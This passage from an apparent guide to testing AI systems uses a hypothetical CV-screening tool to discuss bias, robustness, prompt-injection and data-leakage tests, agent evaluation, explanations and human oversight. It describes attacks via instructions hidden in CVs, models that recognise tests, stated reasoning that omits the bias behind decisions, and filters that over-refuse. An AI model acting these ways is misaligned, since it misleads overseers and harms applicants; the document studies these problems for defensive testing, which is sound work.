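| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | not given |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

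Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. That is possible, but the panel contains only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence for a trend across generations. The evidence is stronger that the direction of bias depends on the model. A test should therefore look for gaps in both directions, and testers can infer little about a model from its predecessor's result.

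The last column of the table shows that changing the name altered Llama's answer in 15 percent of pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out, so a comparison between groups would show only the net gap of three points. An applicant whose result depended on a name has grounds for complaint whatever the size of the gap.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of instability in CV summaries, which makes it especially relevant to the recruitment tool. Four language models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic CVs under names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that evaluated the applicant's fit. When the name changed, the factual sentences stayed largely stable. The evaluation usually did too, but in a minority of cases its wording changed a lot.

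The researchers then had two language models judge the applicants' fit. When the models were given only the evaluative sentence, swapping the applicant's name changed whether the applicant passed in 8.8 percent of comparisons for one model and 10.2 percent for the other. With the full summary, this happened in 4.4 percent of comparisons for both. The evaluative sentences did not consistently disadvantage any group, so a standard parity test would have detected almost nothing wrong.

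Much of this instability was not specific to names. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large change in wording, running the model again with the same name did so too. Testers therefore need to compare the flip rate for changed names with the flip rate for repeated runs. If 5 percent of decisions change with the name and 4 percent change on a repeated run, most of the problem is general unreliability. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using repeated runs to find fragile cases and sending those to a human, which requires no demographic data. The vendor could also drop the evaluative sentence and let recruiters draw their own conclusions from the facts. However, the judges in the study were language models, and human recruiters may react more or less strongly to small changes in wording.

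Keita and colleagues reached a different result on gender. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short rationale. All five models estimated average salaries 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions. A model can evidently favour women when choosing whom to call and men when estimating pay, so the employer should test the decision that its tool influences.

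The test's design also accounts for some of the gap. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager", which an employer might consider relevant to pay. In a follow-up on 300 CVs with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it acted as a senior expert. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Changing one detail at a time, as IMDA advises, avoids this ambiguity. But realistic CVs contain many cues at once, so a thorough tester would first change them together to see whether there is a problem, then one at a time to find the cause.

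## Testing safety, security and robustness

Clause 1.4 of the OECD Principles covers robustness, security and safety together, but a system can have one of these properties without the others. A system is safe to the extent that it avoids harming people, property or the environment. It is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. It is secure if it withstands deliberate attempts to misuse it or reach its data. The definitions of safety and robustness come from *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which reports a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. The paper counts resistance to deliberate attack as one kind of robustness, so robustness and security overlap.

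The recruitment tool's classifier might be robust to changes in the spelling and layout of CVs but still harm older applicants by giving them unfairly low scores. The language model might be safe in ordinary use, summarising every honest applicant's CV accurately, but insecure because it follows an instruction that a dishonest applicant has hidden in a CV.

According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a robustness claim has to identify the part under test, the behaviour it should maintain, the minimum acceptable result and the conditions under which the claim holds. The vendor might claim, for example, that the classifier makes the right shortlisting decision for at least 85 percent of CVs when one word in 50 contains a typing error. Evidence for that claim doesn't show how well the classifier handles scanned documents. The practitioners in the survey also wanted audits to cover components that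 outside suppliers control, which for the recruitment tool means the rented language model.

### Accuracy on clean and damaged CVs

To test the classifier's robustness, the vendor can run it on 500 CVs that trained assessors have already judged, then on copies with typing errors added. Suppose the results are as follows, counting each result as a decision to shortlist or not.

| | Correct with typing errors | Wrong with typing errors | Total |
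|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean CV | 410 | 40 | 450 |
| Wrong on the clean CV | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

The typing errors lower accuracy from 90 to 84 percent, but they change 50 decisions, or 10 percent of the total. Forty become wrong and ten become right. These changes partly cancel out in the accuracy figures, as with the changed names in the hiring studies, so the vendor should also report the share of decisions that changed.

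The uncertainty of the six-point loss depends mainly on the decisions that changed. Its standard error is:

√(40 + 10 − (40 − 10)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.014

The 95 percent interval is therefore about 3.3 to 8.7 points. If the employer's risk committee had allowed a loss of up to five points, this test would be inconclusive. Using the same CVs twice gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, compared with about 4.2 points for 500 clean CVs and 500 different damaged ones.

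The direction of the changes matters too. If 34 of the 40 newly wrong decisions removed qualified applicants from the shortlist, those applicants are losing interviews because of typing errors. Applicants who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language may be affected more often, so the vendor should also break the changes down by group.

A good test uses the kinds of damage found in real inputs, not just typing errors, which are easy to generate. IMDA describes a test of FinMate, a tool from the Singapore company Tookitaki that writes summaries for investigators of suspected money laundering. The testing firm Resaro used 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic faults such as missing values and contradictory figures. The equivalent for CVs would be missing dates, two-column layouts, poor scans and unfamiliar foreign qualifications. The vendor should report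 results for each kind separately, because an overall average could hide a complete failure on scans.

Testers have to decide in advance what behaviour is acceptable. For example, when a CV-scoring system receives a CV with no employment dates, the best response may be to ask the applicant for them instead of producing a score.

### Four tests for the language model

Besides bias, the Starter Kit covers four risks in applications built on language models. The table applies its tests to the CV summaries. The last column lists the parts to examine if the finished tool does badly.

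| Risk | Test of the finished tool | Main metrics | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Compare summaries with the CVs | Share of claims the CV supports; share of important facts included | Document retrieval, if the tool uses it |
| Undesirable content | Summarise ordinary CVs and CVs on sensitive subjects | Share of harmful summaries; share of wrongful refusals | Filters on inputs and outputs |
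| Data leakage | Put invented, marked data in one CV and look for it elsewhere | Share of attempts that reveal it | System prompt, filters, access controls |
| Adversarial prompts | Summarise CVs that contain instructions to the tool | Share of attacks that succeed; quality of summaries under attack | Input filters |

**Inaccuracy.** Testers often have no reference summary to compare with, so they check the tool's summary against the CV. Ready-made metrics for this are usually called "faithfulness" or "grounding". The AI Verify Foundation warns that some check whether the source supports a statement, and others only whether the source contradicts it. If the summary says that an applicant led a team of six and the CV doesn't mention a team, the claim fails the first kind of check and passes the second.

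To find omissions, testers can have one language model write questions about the key facts in the CV and another answer them using only the summary. The more questions the second model answers correctly, the more complete the summary. IMDA notes that a summary that copies the whole source would score perfectly on both grounding and completeness, so testers should also measure length. They also need to decide which facts are essential, because a summary of a nurse's CV that includes nine facts out of ten is inadequate if it omits the nurse's professional registration.

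Testing the steps inside an application can help developers locate errors, as a test at Changi General Hospital in Singapore shows. The hospital's tool extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The testing firm Softserve first compared the final output with an expert's version. It then checked the extracted facts separately and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, developers can look for the error in the step that turns facts into a recommendation. Both extra checks used simple scripts, which also reduced the hospital's reliance on an LLM judge.

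**Undesirable content.** The recruitment tool is unlikely to insult anyone, but its filters could easily block too much. An applicant who has counselled drug users or investigated sexual offences will have a CV full of words that a crude filter would flag as harmful. If the tool refuses to summarise the CV, the applicant is at a disadvantage, yet the tool would still pass a test that counts only harmful outputs. The XSTest benchmark checks for this problem with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 that a model should refuse. For the recruitment tool, a few dozen real CVs from such occupations would be more informative.

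When the filter blocks a harmless CV, the vendor should check the score the filter gave it. A score just over the blocking threshold suggests that the threshold is too strict, while a very high score suggests that the filter handles the context incorrectly. Relaxing the threshold will let more harmful text through, so the vendor has to repeat both tests afterwards.

**Data leakage.** Testers can put an invented phone number or phrase, known as a canary, in one applicant's CV and then search for it in everyone else's summaries. They should also record cases in which the tool complies with a request for private data but gives incorrect data, because IMDA treats such compliance as a warning sign. They can run the same test with and without an instruction such as "never reveal personal data" to see whether it has any effect. But it is safer to keep data away from the model, for example by giving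 it one CV at a time with no memory of the others.

**Adversarial prompts.** An attacker can prompt a language model directly or plant instructions in a document that it will process. Applicants never prompt the recruitment tool, but they write the documents it summarises, so planted instructions are the main concern. IMDA recommends listing every source that outsiders can influence, planting test instructions there and then using the application normally. The application should treat the instructions as text in a document and not follow them. Testers should measure the quality of the summaries with and without attacks, because an attack that fails to achieve its aim can still make the summary worse.

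Suppose six of 200 doctored CVs get a better summary than they deserve, a success rate of 3 percent. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^10). Applicants don't see their summaries, but they could practise on a similar public model. The success rate also depends on the testers' skill, so the vendor should report who attacked the tool and for how long.

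Even a perfect result would not show that the tool is secure, because attackers can also tamper with training data or exploit ordinary software faults. IMDA says that prompt tests have to accompany conventional cybersecurity work. AI Verify's 14 security checks are all process checks, so completing them doesn't replace trying to break into the tool.

### What a letter grade hides

Moonshot, an open-source tool from the AI Verify Foundation, runs sets of test prompts against an application and can summarise the results as grades from A to E. Its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the results as "clear and intuitive". The grades are easy to read, but finding out what they mean takes some work.

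The software page for AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot* includes a sample test of toxic language that grades scores in bands of 20 points. Lower scores are better, so 0 to 19 gets an A, 20 to 39 gets a B, and so on. If the score is the percentage of toxic responses, an application with none gets the same grade as one with 19 in every 100, but a small increase from 19 to 20 lowers the grade to a B.

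To test for data disclosure, Moonshot sends requests that an application should refuse, and an LLM judge decides whether the application refused them. A higher refusal rate earns a better grade, so an application that refused every request, including legitimate ones, would get the highest grade. In the worked example in AI Verify Foundation's *Components of Moonshot*, a score of 50 percent earns a C.

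The titles of the tests can mislead a buyer even more than the letters. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists what each set contains:

| Title | Contents | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Multiple-choice and similar questions on general knowledge | 17,487 |
| | Questions about Singapore | 276 |
| Data disclosure | General requests that concern privacy | 100 |
| Adversarial prompts | Attempts to override a model's instructions | 251 |

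None of these prompts involves a CV, so the recruitment tool could get an A for hallucination without anyone checking whether it invents degrees, and an A for data disclosure without anyone checking whether it mixes up applicants. IMDA notes that the privacy prompts don't directly test for leakage.

AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* advises users to judge for themselves whether the grades are acceptable, and it offers a file with every prompt, response and evaluation. A buyer should ask for that file and read the failures, because a 99 percent pass rate is less reassuring if the remaining 1 percent are invented criminal records rather than clumsy sentences.

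### Seventeen applications under test

The best public account of how companies carry out such tests comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, launched in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of all these organisations and firms were in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. Every application had to be in use or intended for use. Someone other than its builder or deployer had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. Twelve had a human in the loop. Fifteen produced summaries, so the Pilot is relevant to the recruitment tool.

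| Choice | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Risks | Inaccuracy 15; breach of rules specific to the use 9; unsafe content 9; damage to reputation 5; unfair bias 5; security 3; inappropriate data disclosure 3; too little transparency for users 1 |
| Test data | Simulated situations 10; data specific to the application 9; red teaming 7; benchmark tests 5 |
| Evaluators | Human review 13 or 14; LLM judges 13 or 14; fixed rules 9 or 10; measures of text similarity 5; other models 4 |

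Most participants combined several methods. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail or cause harm. Benchmark tests were the least common method because public question sets rarely fit a particular company's documents and rules. Participants used them mostly to check for general risks such as toxic content. The ranges in the last row reflect small differences between the Foundation's text and its table.

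The tests were fairly small. Many pairs of companies spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases, enough to find common faults but not rare ones. The biggest obstacle was test data, which 13 of the 17 found hard to obtain or create. Five had trouble with technical access to the application and five with confidentiality.

Public test sets were not enough to test CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Its organisers worried most that attackers might trick it into calling a fraudulent message genuine. The testing firm Advai started with public test sets, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another, which gave a quick overview. It then used 386 prompts written by people, some with doctored content or small changes typical of scams. IMDA reports that tests designed for the service were essential for finding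 its particular weaknesses.

A large number of prompts can also make a test seem more varied than it is. For a customer service chatbot from the company Fourtitude, the testing firm AIDX used language models to turn 68 questions about culture, race, religion and general safety into 680 adversarial prompts. This is a sensible way to explore different wordings, but the prompts still cover only the subjects of the original 68 questions.

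The AI Verify Foundation drew four main lessons from the Pilot:

- Decide which risks matter for the particular use before choosing tests.
- Expect to create test data, because suitable data seldom exists.
- Test inside the application as well as its final output.
- Use LLM judges, but design them carefully and have people check them.

It also found that organisations underestimate how much time they will need from human experts, who have to choose risks, label data, check the judges and interpret the results. These lessons are credible because many different pairs of companies ran into the same problems. However, the companies were volunteers, and the lessons don't show which test methods find the most faults.

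The organisers did not collect the test results, so the Pilot provides no pass rate for the 17 applications and no estimate of how often such applications fail. A company that took part can truthfully say that an outside firm tested its product, but taking part is not evidence that the product did well.

The Pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 places by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total probably includes the Pilot's 17, since the latest group added 13. Two of the new cases concern recruitment. Asenion tested SAVOS, a hiring agent from impress.ai, and AIDX tested how the job site Jobstreet measures the fit between people and jobs. The announcement doesn't include the methods or results of either test, so an employer considering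 a similar product would need to ask the companies for them.

### Safety in more than one language

In one of the Pilot's case studies, the testing firm Vulcan tested a manufacturer's internal chatbot, which answered staff questions about products in English or Chinese. Vulcan tried to make the chatbot reveal confidential specifications and its system prompt. IMDA reports that safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese.

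The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, has studied the same problem in language models. It ran a joint exercise to test whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

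The participants found several kinds of failure that an English test would miss. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Invented or meaningless text was more common in languages with less training data, such as Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect, because a blunt "no" would be impolite. An LLM judge that looks for blunt refusals could mark a polite one as a failure, and a judge that checks only the opening warning could pass a response that contains harmful instructions.

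An employer that receives CVs in Polish should therefore test the tool on Polish CVs and have a Polish speaker check the LLM judge. A translated version of the English test set is a reasonable start, but it won't include the abbreviations, qualifications and layouts that Polish applicants use.

### What agents add

An agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools. Suppose the vendor adds one to the recruitment tool to look up references, arrange interviews and email applicants. Tests then need to cover the agent's actions as well as its text. The harm it can do depends on its permissions. A mistake affects one person if the agent can read only that applicant's file, but an agent that can email everyone in the database could send 20,000 rejections by mistake.

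Errors also accumulate over long sequences of actions. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 30-step task without a mistake only 74 percent of the time (0.99^30). It may correct some errors, but it may also base later steps on them.

The institutes' third joint exercise tested AI agents. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes its two parts. In the part Singapore led, participants tested two anonymous models on leaking sensitive information and on fraud, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages. Two other models acted as judges, and people checked their judgments.

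| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Pass rate in English | About 40% |
| Highest pass rate in any language, Model A | About 57% |
| Highest pass rate in any language, Model B | About 35% |
| Highest pass rate in an earlier exercise on conversation | About 99% |
| Disagreement between LLM judges and people | About 23% for one judge, 28% for the other |

The agents did much worse than the models in the earlier exercise. The two exercises used different models and topics, and the agents had few safeguards by design, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of agency alone. The absolute figures also probably don't apply to newer models. But the comparison is a good reason not to accept a chatbot's safety results as evidence about an agent built on the same model. Results in English were only slightly better overall than in other languages, and in some cases they were worse.

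The disagreement between judges and people is a serious problem for automating such tests. For most languages, the judges missed nuances and inconsistencies, so they were more lenient than people. UK AISI concludes that the judges can't yet reliably replace people in assessing what an agent did.

Testers have to examine the whole sequence of actions, not only the result. The recruitment agent might write a perfect summary but also open ten other applicants' files. The summary would pass, even though the agent had read private data without a reason. A useful test records each time the agent uses a tool and checks it against a list of permitted actions. At the end, testers should inspect the outbox and the database themselves, because the agent's report may be wrong. They should run the test in an isolated copy of the system, with invented applicants and no connection to real email.

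In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested how well two open models could complete hacking tasks. Both models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. When a test measures dangerous abilities, such faults can make a model seem safer than it is. The institutes also doubled the limit on how much text an agent could process in each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), which produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warns that more capable models might benefit more from a higher limit, so testers should check the limit again for each new model.

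Recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good score before release may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test. UK AISI suggests that realistic tasks and tools may make detection less likely. The employer can also have people check a random sample of the recruitment tool's real work each month against the same criteria, and compare the failure rate with the rate before launch. If the rate is clearly higher in real use, the employer should rely on that figure, whether the model recognised the test or the test CVs were too easy.

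## Checking transparency, explainability, human oversight and accountability

Organisations tend to rely on documents to check these principles. Testing whether applicants understand a notice, or whether recruiters spot a wrong score, takes volunteers, time and some skill in running experiments, whereas a tester can measure a classifier's error rate without volunteers. Documents are also a natural source of evidence because these principles concern how an organisation uses and manages a model as much as what the model does. Of AI Verify's 42 checks on transparency, explainability, accountability, human oversight and inclusive growth, only one is a technical test.

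Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists and experiments as ways to test human oversight. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have been trained and whether there is a stop button. An experiment would measure which errors reviewers catch while monitoring the system for a set time. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it with oversight that doesn't work. The experiment costs far more, and its result may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining them, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. For a high-risk tool, it is safer to pair each important document with at least one small test from the start.

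| Document | Test of the practice | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to applicants | Ask readers what it means and what they would do | Share who find and understand each message |
| Factors behind a score | Change a factor and score the applicant again | How far the score moves |
| Oversight procedure | Plant errors in the reviewers' work | Share caught, and share of false alarms |
| Logging policy | Trace a random sample of decisions | Share traced completely |
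| Manual for switching off the tool | Switch the score off on a working day | Time taken, and whether hiring continued |

### Whether applicants understand the notice

An organisation can publish a disclosure that doesn't reach the people who need it. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) compares two recruitment notices from the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. The one for US applicants acknowledges the use of AI but says that "such technologies are not used to make automated decisions". The one for the EU, the UK and some other places says that AI may help with decisions such as shortlisting candidates or ranking applications. Both statements could be true, since a tool that ranks people doesn't formally decide anything. But if US applicants go through the same system, as the paper infers, they would have to read a notice meant for other countries to learn about the ranking. Either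 notice would support a "yes" on AI Verify's process 1.1.2, which covers telling people that an organisation uses AI.

Medicines regulators have about 20 years' experience with a similar problem. Sherwood's *User test* explains that EU law requires the leaflet in a medicine's package to reflect consultations with patients, who should be able to find information, understand it and act on it. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Developing standards for labelling dispensed medicines* (2021) says the industry's usual pass mark is for 90 percent of participants to find the information and 90 percent of those to show that they understand it, which means 81 percent of all participants do both.

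The UK regulator MHRA's *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* also requires open questions that place the reader in a situation. Each question must meet the pass mark by itself, so good results on one message can't make up for bad results on another. For a rejection notice, a tester might ask, "You think the software misread your CV. What would you do now?" A reader who points to the paragraph on human review but believes that a review costs money has found the information without understanding it.

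Such tests can be small. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) used 40 members of the public in four rounds of ten. An employer could test its notice the same way, rewriting it between rounds. Ten people are enough to find a confusing sentence, but not to prove that the final wording passes. If 33 of 40 new readers find and understand the message, the rate is 83 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 68 to 91 percent.

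Asking people whether they remember a notice is easier but less reliable. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 98 percent of people who had seen an AI label recalled it, and 79 percent of another group recalled a disclosure that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. But 29.5 percent of a control group that was shown no AI label also reported seeing one.

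A tester can correct for guessing. Suppose 60 percent of readers say that a rejection notice mentioned AI, and 30 percent of volunteers in a control group say the same after reading a version that didn't mention it. If readers who missed the mention guessed at the same rate as the control group, the share who noticed it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 43 percent.

People who notice a disclosure may also change their behavior very little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which a basic AI label had no significant effect on how they saw the system. Explicit warnings that the AI tended to flatter users lowered trust slightly but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. Getting advice from a chatbot is very different from having an application rejected, but the result is a good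 reason to count how many applicants ask for a review as well as how many remember the notice.

The readers should include people who use screen readers. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated media, blind and low-vision participants often missed labels that sighted participants found simple and clear.

AI Verify's process 1.1.3 comes closest to a comprehension test, because its suggested evidence includes interviews and questionnaires after people have tried a system. However, it applies only to generative AI, and it covers whether people know they are dealing with AI, not whether they understand a decision about them.

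### Feature attribution, step by step

A common method for the one technical test, process 2.1.1 on feature contributions, uses Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the gains from co-operation among the players in a game. Here the players are the classifier's inputs, or features, and the amount to be divided is the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

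Suppose the classifier uses only experience and postcode. The average applicant scores 50, and one applicant scores 46. The tester works out what the classifier would predict from only some of this applicant's details, usually by filling in the others with values from many other applicants and averaging the results.

| Details known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Experience only | 62 |
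| Postcode only | 44 |
| Both | 46 |

The effect of adding a feature depends on what the model already knows, so the method tries every order and takes the average.

| Order | Effect of experience | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 62 − 50 = +12 | 46 − 62 = −16 |
| Postcode first | 46 − 44 = +2 | 44 − 50 = −6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +7 | −11 |

The two values add up to −4, which is the gap between this applicant's 46 and the average of 50. The method works the same way for more features, but 20 features have more than a million possible combinations, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

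### Why a correct attribution can mislead

The first table shows that this applicant's score would average 62 with other applicants' postcodes, because experience counts for more when the postcode doesn't count against the applicant. A recruiter who reads that the postcode lowered the score by 11 points might instead expect a score of 57 with a typical postcode. If the cut-off for the shortlist is 60, the recruiter would then wrongly conclude that the postcode made no difference to the outcome.

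Shapley values also depend on the comparison group. This applicant's experience adds seven points compared with all applicants, but could lower the score compared with the shortlist. And filling in details from other people can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience, whose scores may mean very little.

An attribution can also mislead when features carry similar information. It may split one effect between postcode and distance from the office, so that each looks unimportant. A characteristic that the classifier never receives, such as gender, can't appear in the attribution, even if career breaks partly indicate it. An attribution therefore can't replace comparing results across groups.

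An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. To check this, the vendor can take 200 applicants, replace the value of each applicant's top-ranked feature with a typical value, and run the classifier again. It can then do the same with a feature ranked near the bottom. If both changes move the scores equally far, the rankings aren't faithful. The rankings are too unstable to send to anyone if the top feature changes when the software draws a new sample.

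An attribution may be useless to a rejected applicant even if it correctly shows how much each factor affected the score. For example, "Experience +7, postcode −11" doesn't show the cut-off or whether the software read the CV correctly. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), job seekers who tried a system that explained hiring decisions valued feedback they could act on. Advice on gaining experience may help with the next application, but clause 1.3 also covers challenging the decision already made.

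A direct test would use volunteers' own CVs. The tester makes the tool misread one fact, such as recording two years of experience instead of eight, and compares how many volunteers find the mistake with and without the explanation. An explanation that gives the recorded value ("two years of experience") will probably help volunteers much more than one that names only the factor ("experience").

### When a language model gives its own reasons

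The only explainability check that AI Verify applies to generative AI, process 2.2.1, is mainly about documenting why the organisation chose a model that is hard to explain. In practice, many people rely on the model's chain of thought, its own account of its reasoning. This is easy to read, but there is now good evidence that it can leave out what determined the answer.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whom to interview from CVs that differed in signals of race or gender. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female applicants. When models gave brief reasons for biased decisions, neither keyword searches nor a second language model found any mention of race or gender in those reasons.

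The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason before answering. Its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender for 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned this, so a recruiter who checked the reasoning for bias would have found no sign of it. Some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between runs, but that can't explain the overall gap of 10 to 11 percent between groups.

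According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, the reasoning a model states often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. When researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, models often invented a derivation for it and didn't mention the hint. But the problem varies by task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that models can keep writing reasons long after settling on an answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the problem is bad in CV screening because a plausible justification is easy to write after the decision.

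*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests from earlier research that a vendor could use:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning.
- Rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler.

If removing the reasoning or adding a mistake to it doesn't change the answer, the reasoning probably had little effect on the answer. Rephrasing the reasoning should also leave the answer unchanged. Good results on all four tests would still not show that the reasoning is complete, because a model could use the applicant's name in addition to the reasons it states. The vendor should therefore also run a perturbation test and count how often the stated reasons mention the detail that changed the decision.

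The recruitment tool's vendor should not have the language model write the reasons in rejection notices. The classifier produced the score, so the language model would be making up a plausible explanation for it. The reasons should come from the classifier's recorded inputs and tested attributions.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this kind until 2 December 2027.

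*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions, such as whether the interface is designed to reduce over-reliance, whether more than one person reviews each case and whether reviewers can adjust rankings. An employer could answer these questions from design documents and staff procedures without knowing how often its recruiters catch a wrong score.

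AI Verify recommends logging whether a human accepted or rejected each recommendation, but counting rejections doesn't show whether human oversight is working. If recruiters reject only 2 percent of a hiring tool's recommendations, the tool may be very accurate or the recruiters may not be paying attention.

The employer can test which of these explanations is right by planting errors. It could take 200 past cases that experts have judged, alter 50 of the outputs (for example, by lowering a good applicant's score or reversing a fact in a summary) and mix all 200 into the recruiters' work. Recruiters should know that such tests happen, but not when. The cases should come from closed vacancies so that nobody loses an interview.

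The employer then reports the share of planted errors that recruiters caught, the share of correct outputs they wrongly rejected, and the share of errors they corrected in the final decision. The second share is needed because a recruiter who rejected every output would catch every error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the aim as appropriate reliance, which means intervening when outputs are wrong and trusting the system when it works well. If recruiters catch 35 of the 50 errors, the catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 56 to 81 percent.

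In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a test like this with 12 experts who used an AI assistant to rate teaching videos. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and planted 26 errors in its scores.

| Result | Rate |
|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 44% |
| Scores that were too high | 51% |
| Scores that were too low | 40% |
| Errors of two points on a five-point scale | 29% |
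| Errors of four points | 55% |
| Correct scores wrongly rejected | 10% |

The lower catch rate for scores that were too low would be a bad sign if it also held in recruitment, because applicants lose interviews when their scores are too low. The experts changed their own ratings in only 21 percent of the cases with planted errors, but they had rated every video before seeing the AI's score, so keeping their rating was often the right response. A recruiter who sees the score first has no earlier judgement to go back to, so the employer could test whether recruiters catch more errors when they read the CV before the score.

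*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends comparing at least three conditions: people working alone, people seeing a prediction without reasons, and people seeing a prediction with reasons linked to evidence. The comparison is necessary because explanations don't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The recruitment review also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others.

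Recruiters can't catch errors in applications they never open. If they open 3 percent of low-scoring applications and notice 60 percent of the wrong scores among them, they catch fewer than 2 percent of all wrongly low scores (0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018). Training them to notice more errors could raise that figure to 3 percent at most. The employer could instead give recruiters a weekly random sample of low-scoring applications with the scores hidden.

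### How people respond to biased advice

Reviewers may also pass on a bias that is invisible in any single case. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable CV-screening tasks. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two white and two non-white candidates were similarly qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Choosing three qualified candidates therefore meant taking two from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control how biased the recommendations were. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

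| AI recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without the AI, participants showed almost no preference between white and non-white candidates. With it, they closely followed its preference, whichever group it favoured. Even those who considered the advice poor sometimes followed it. When the AI always recommended non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates.

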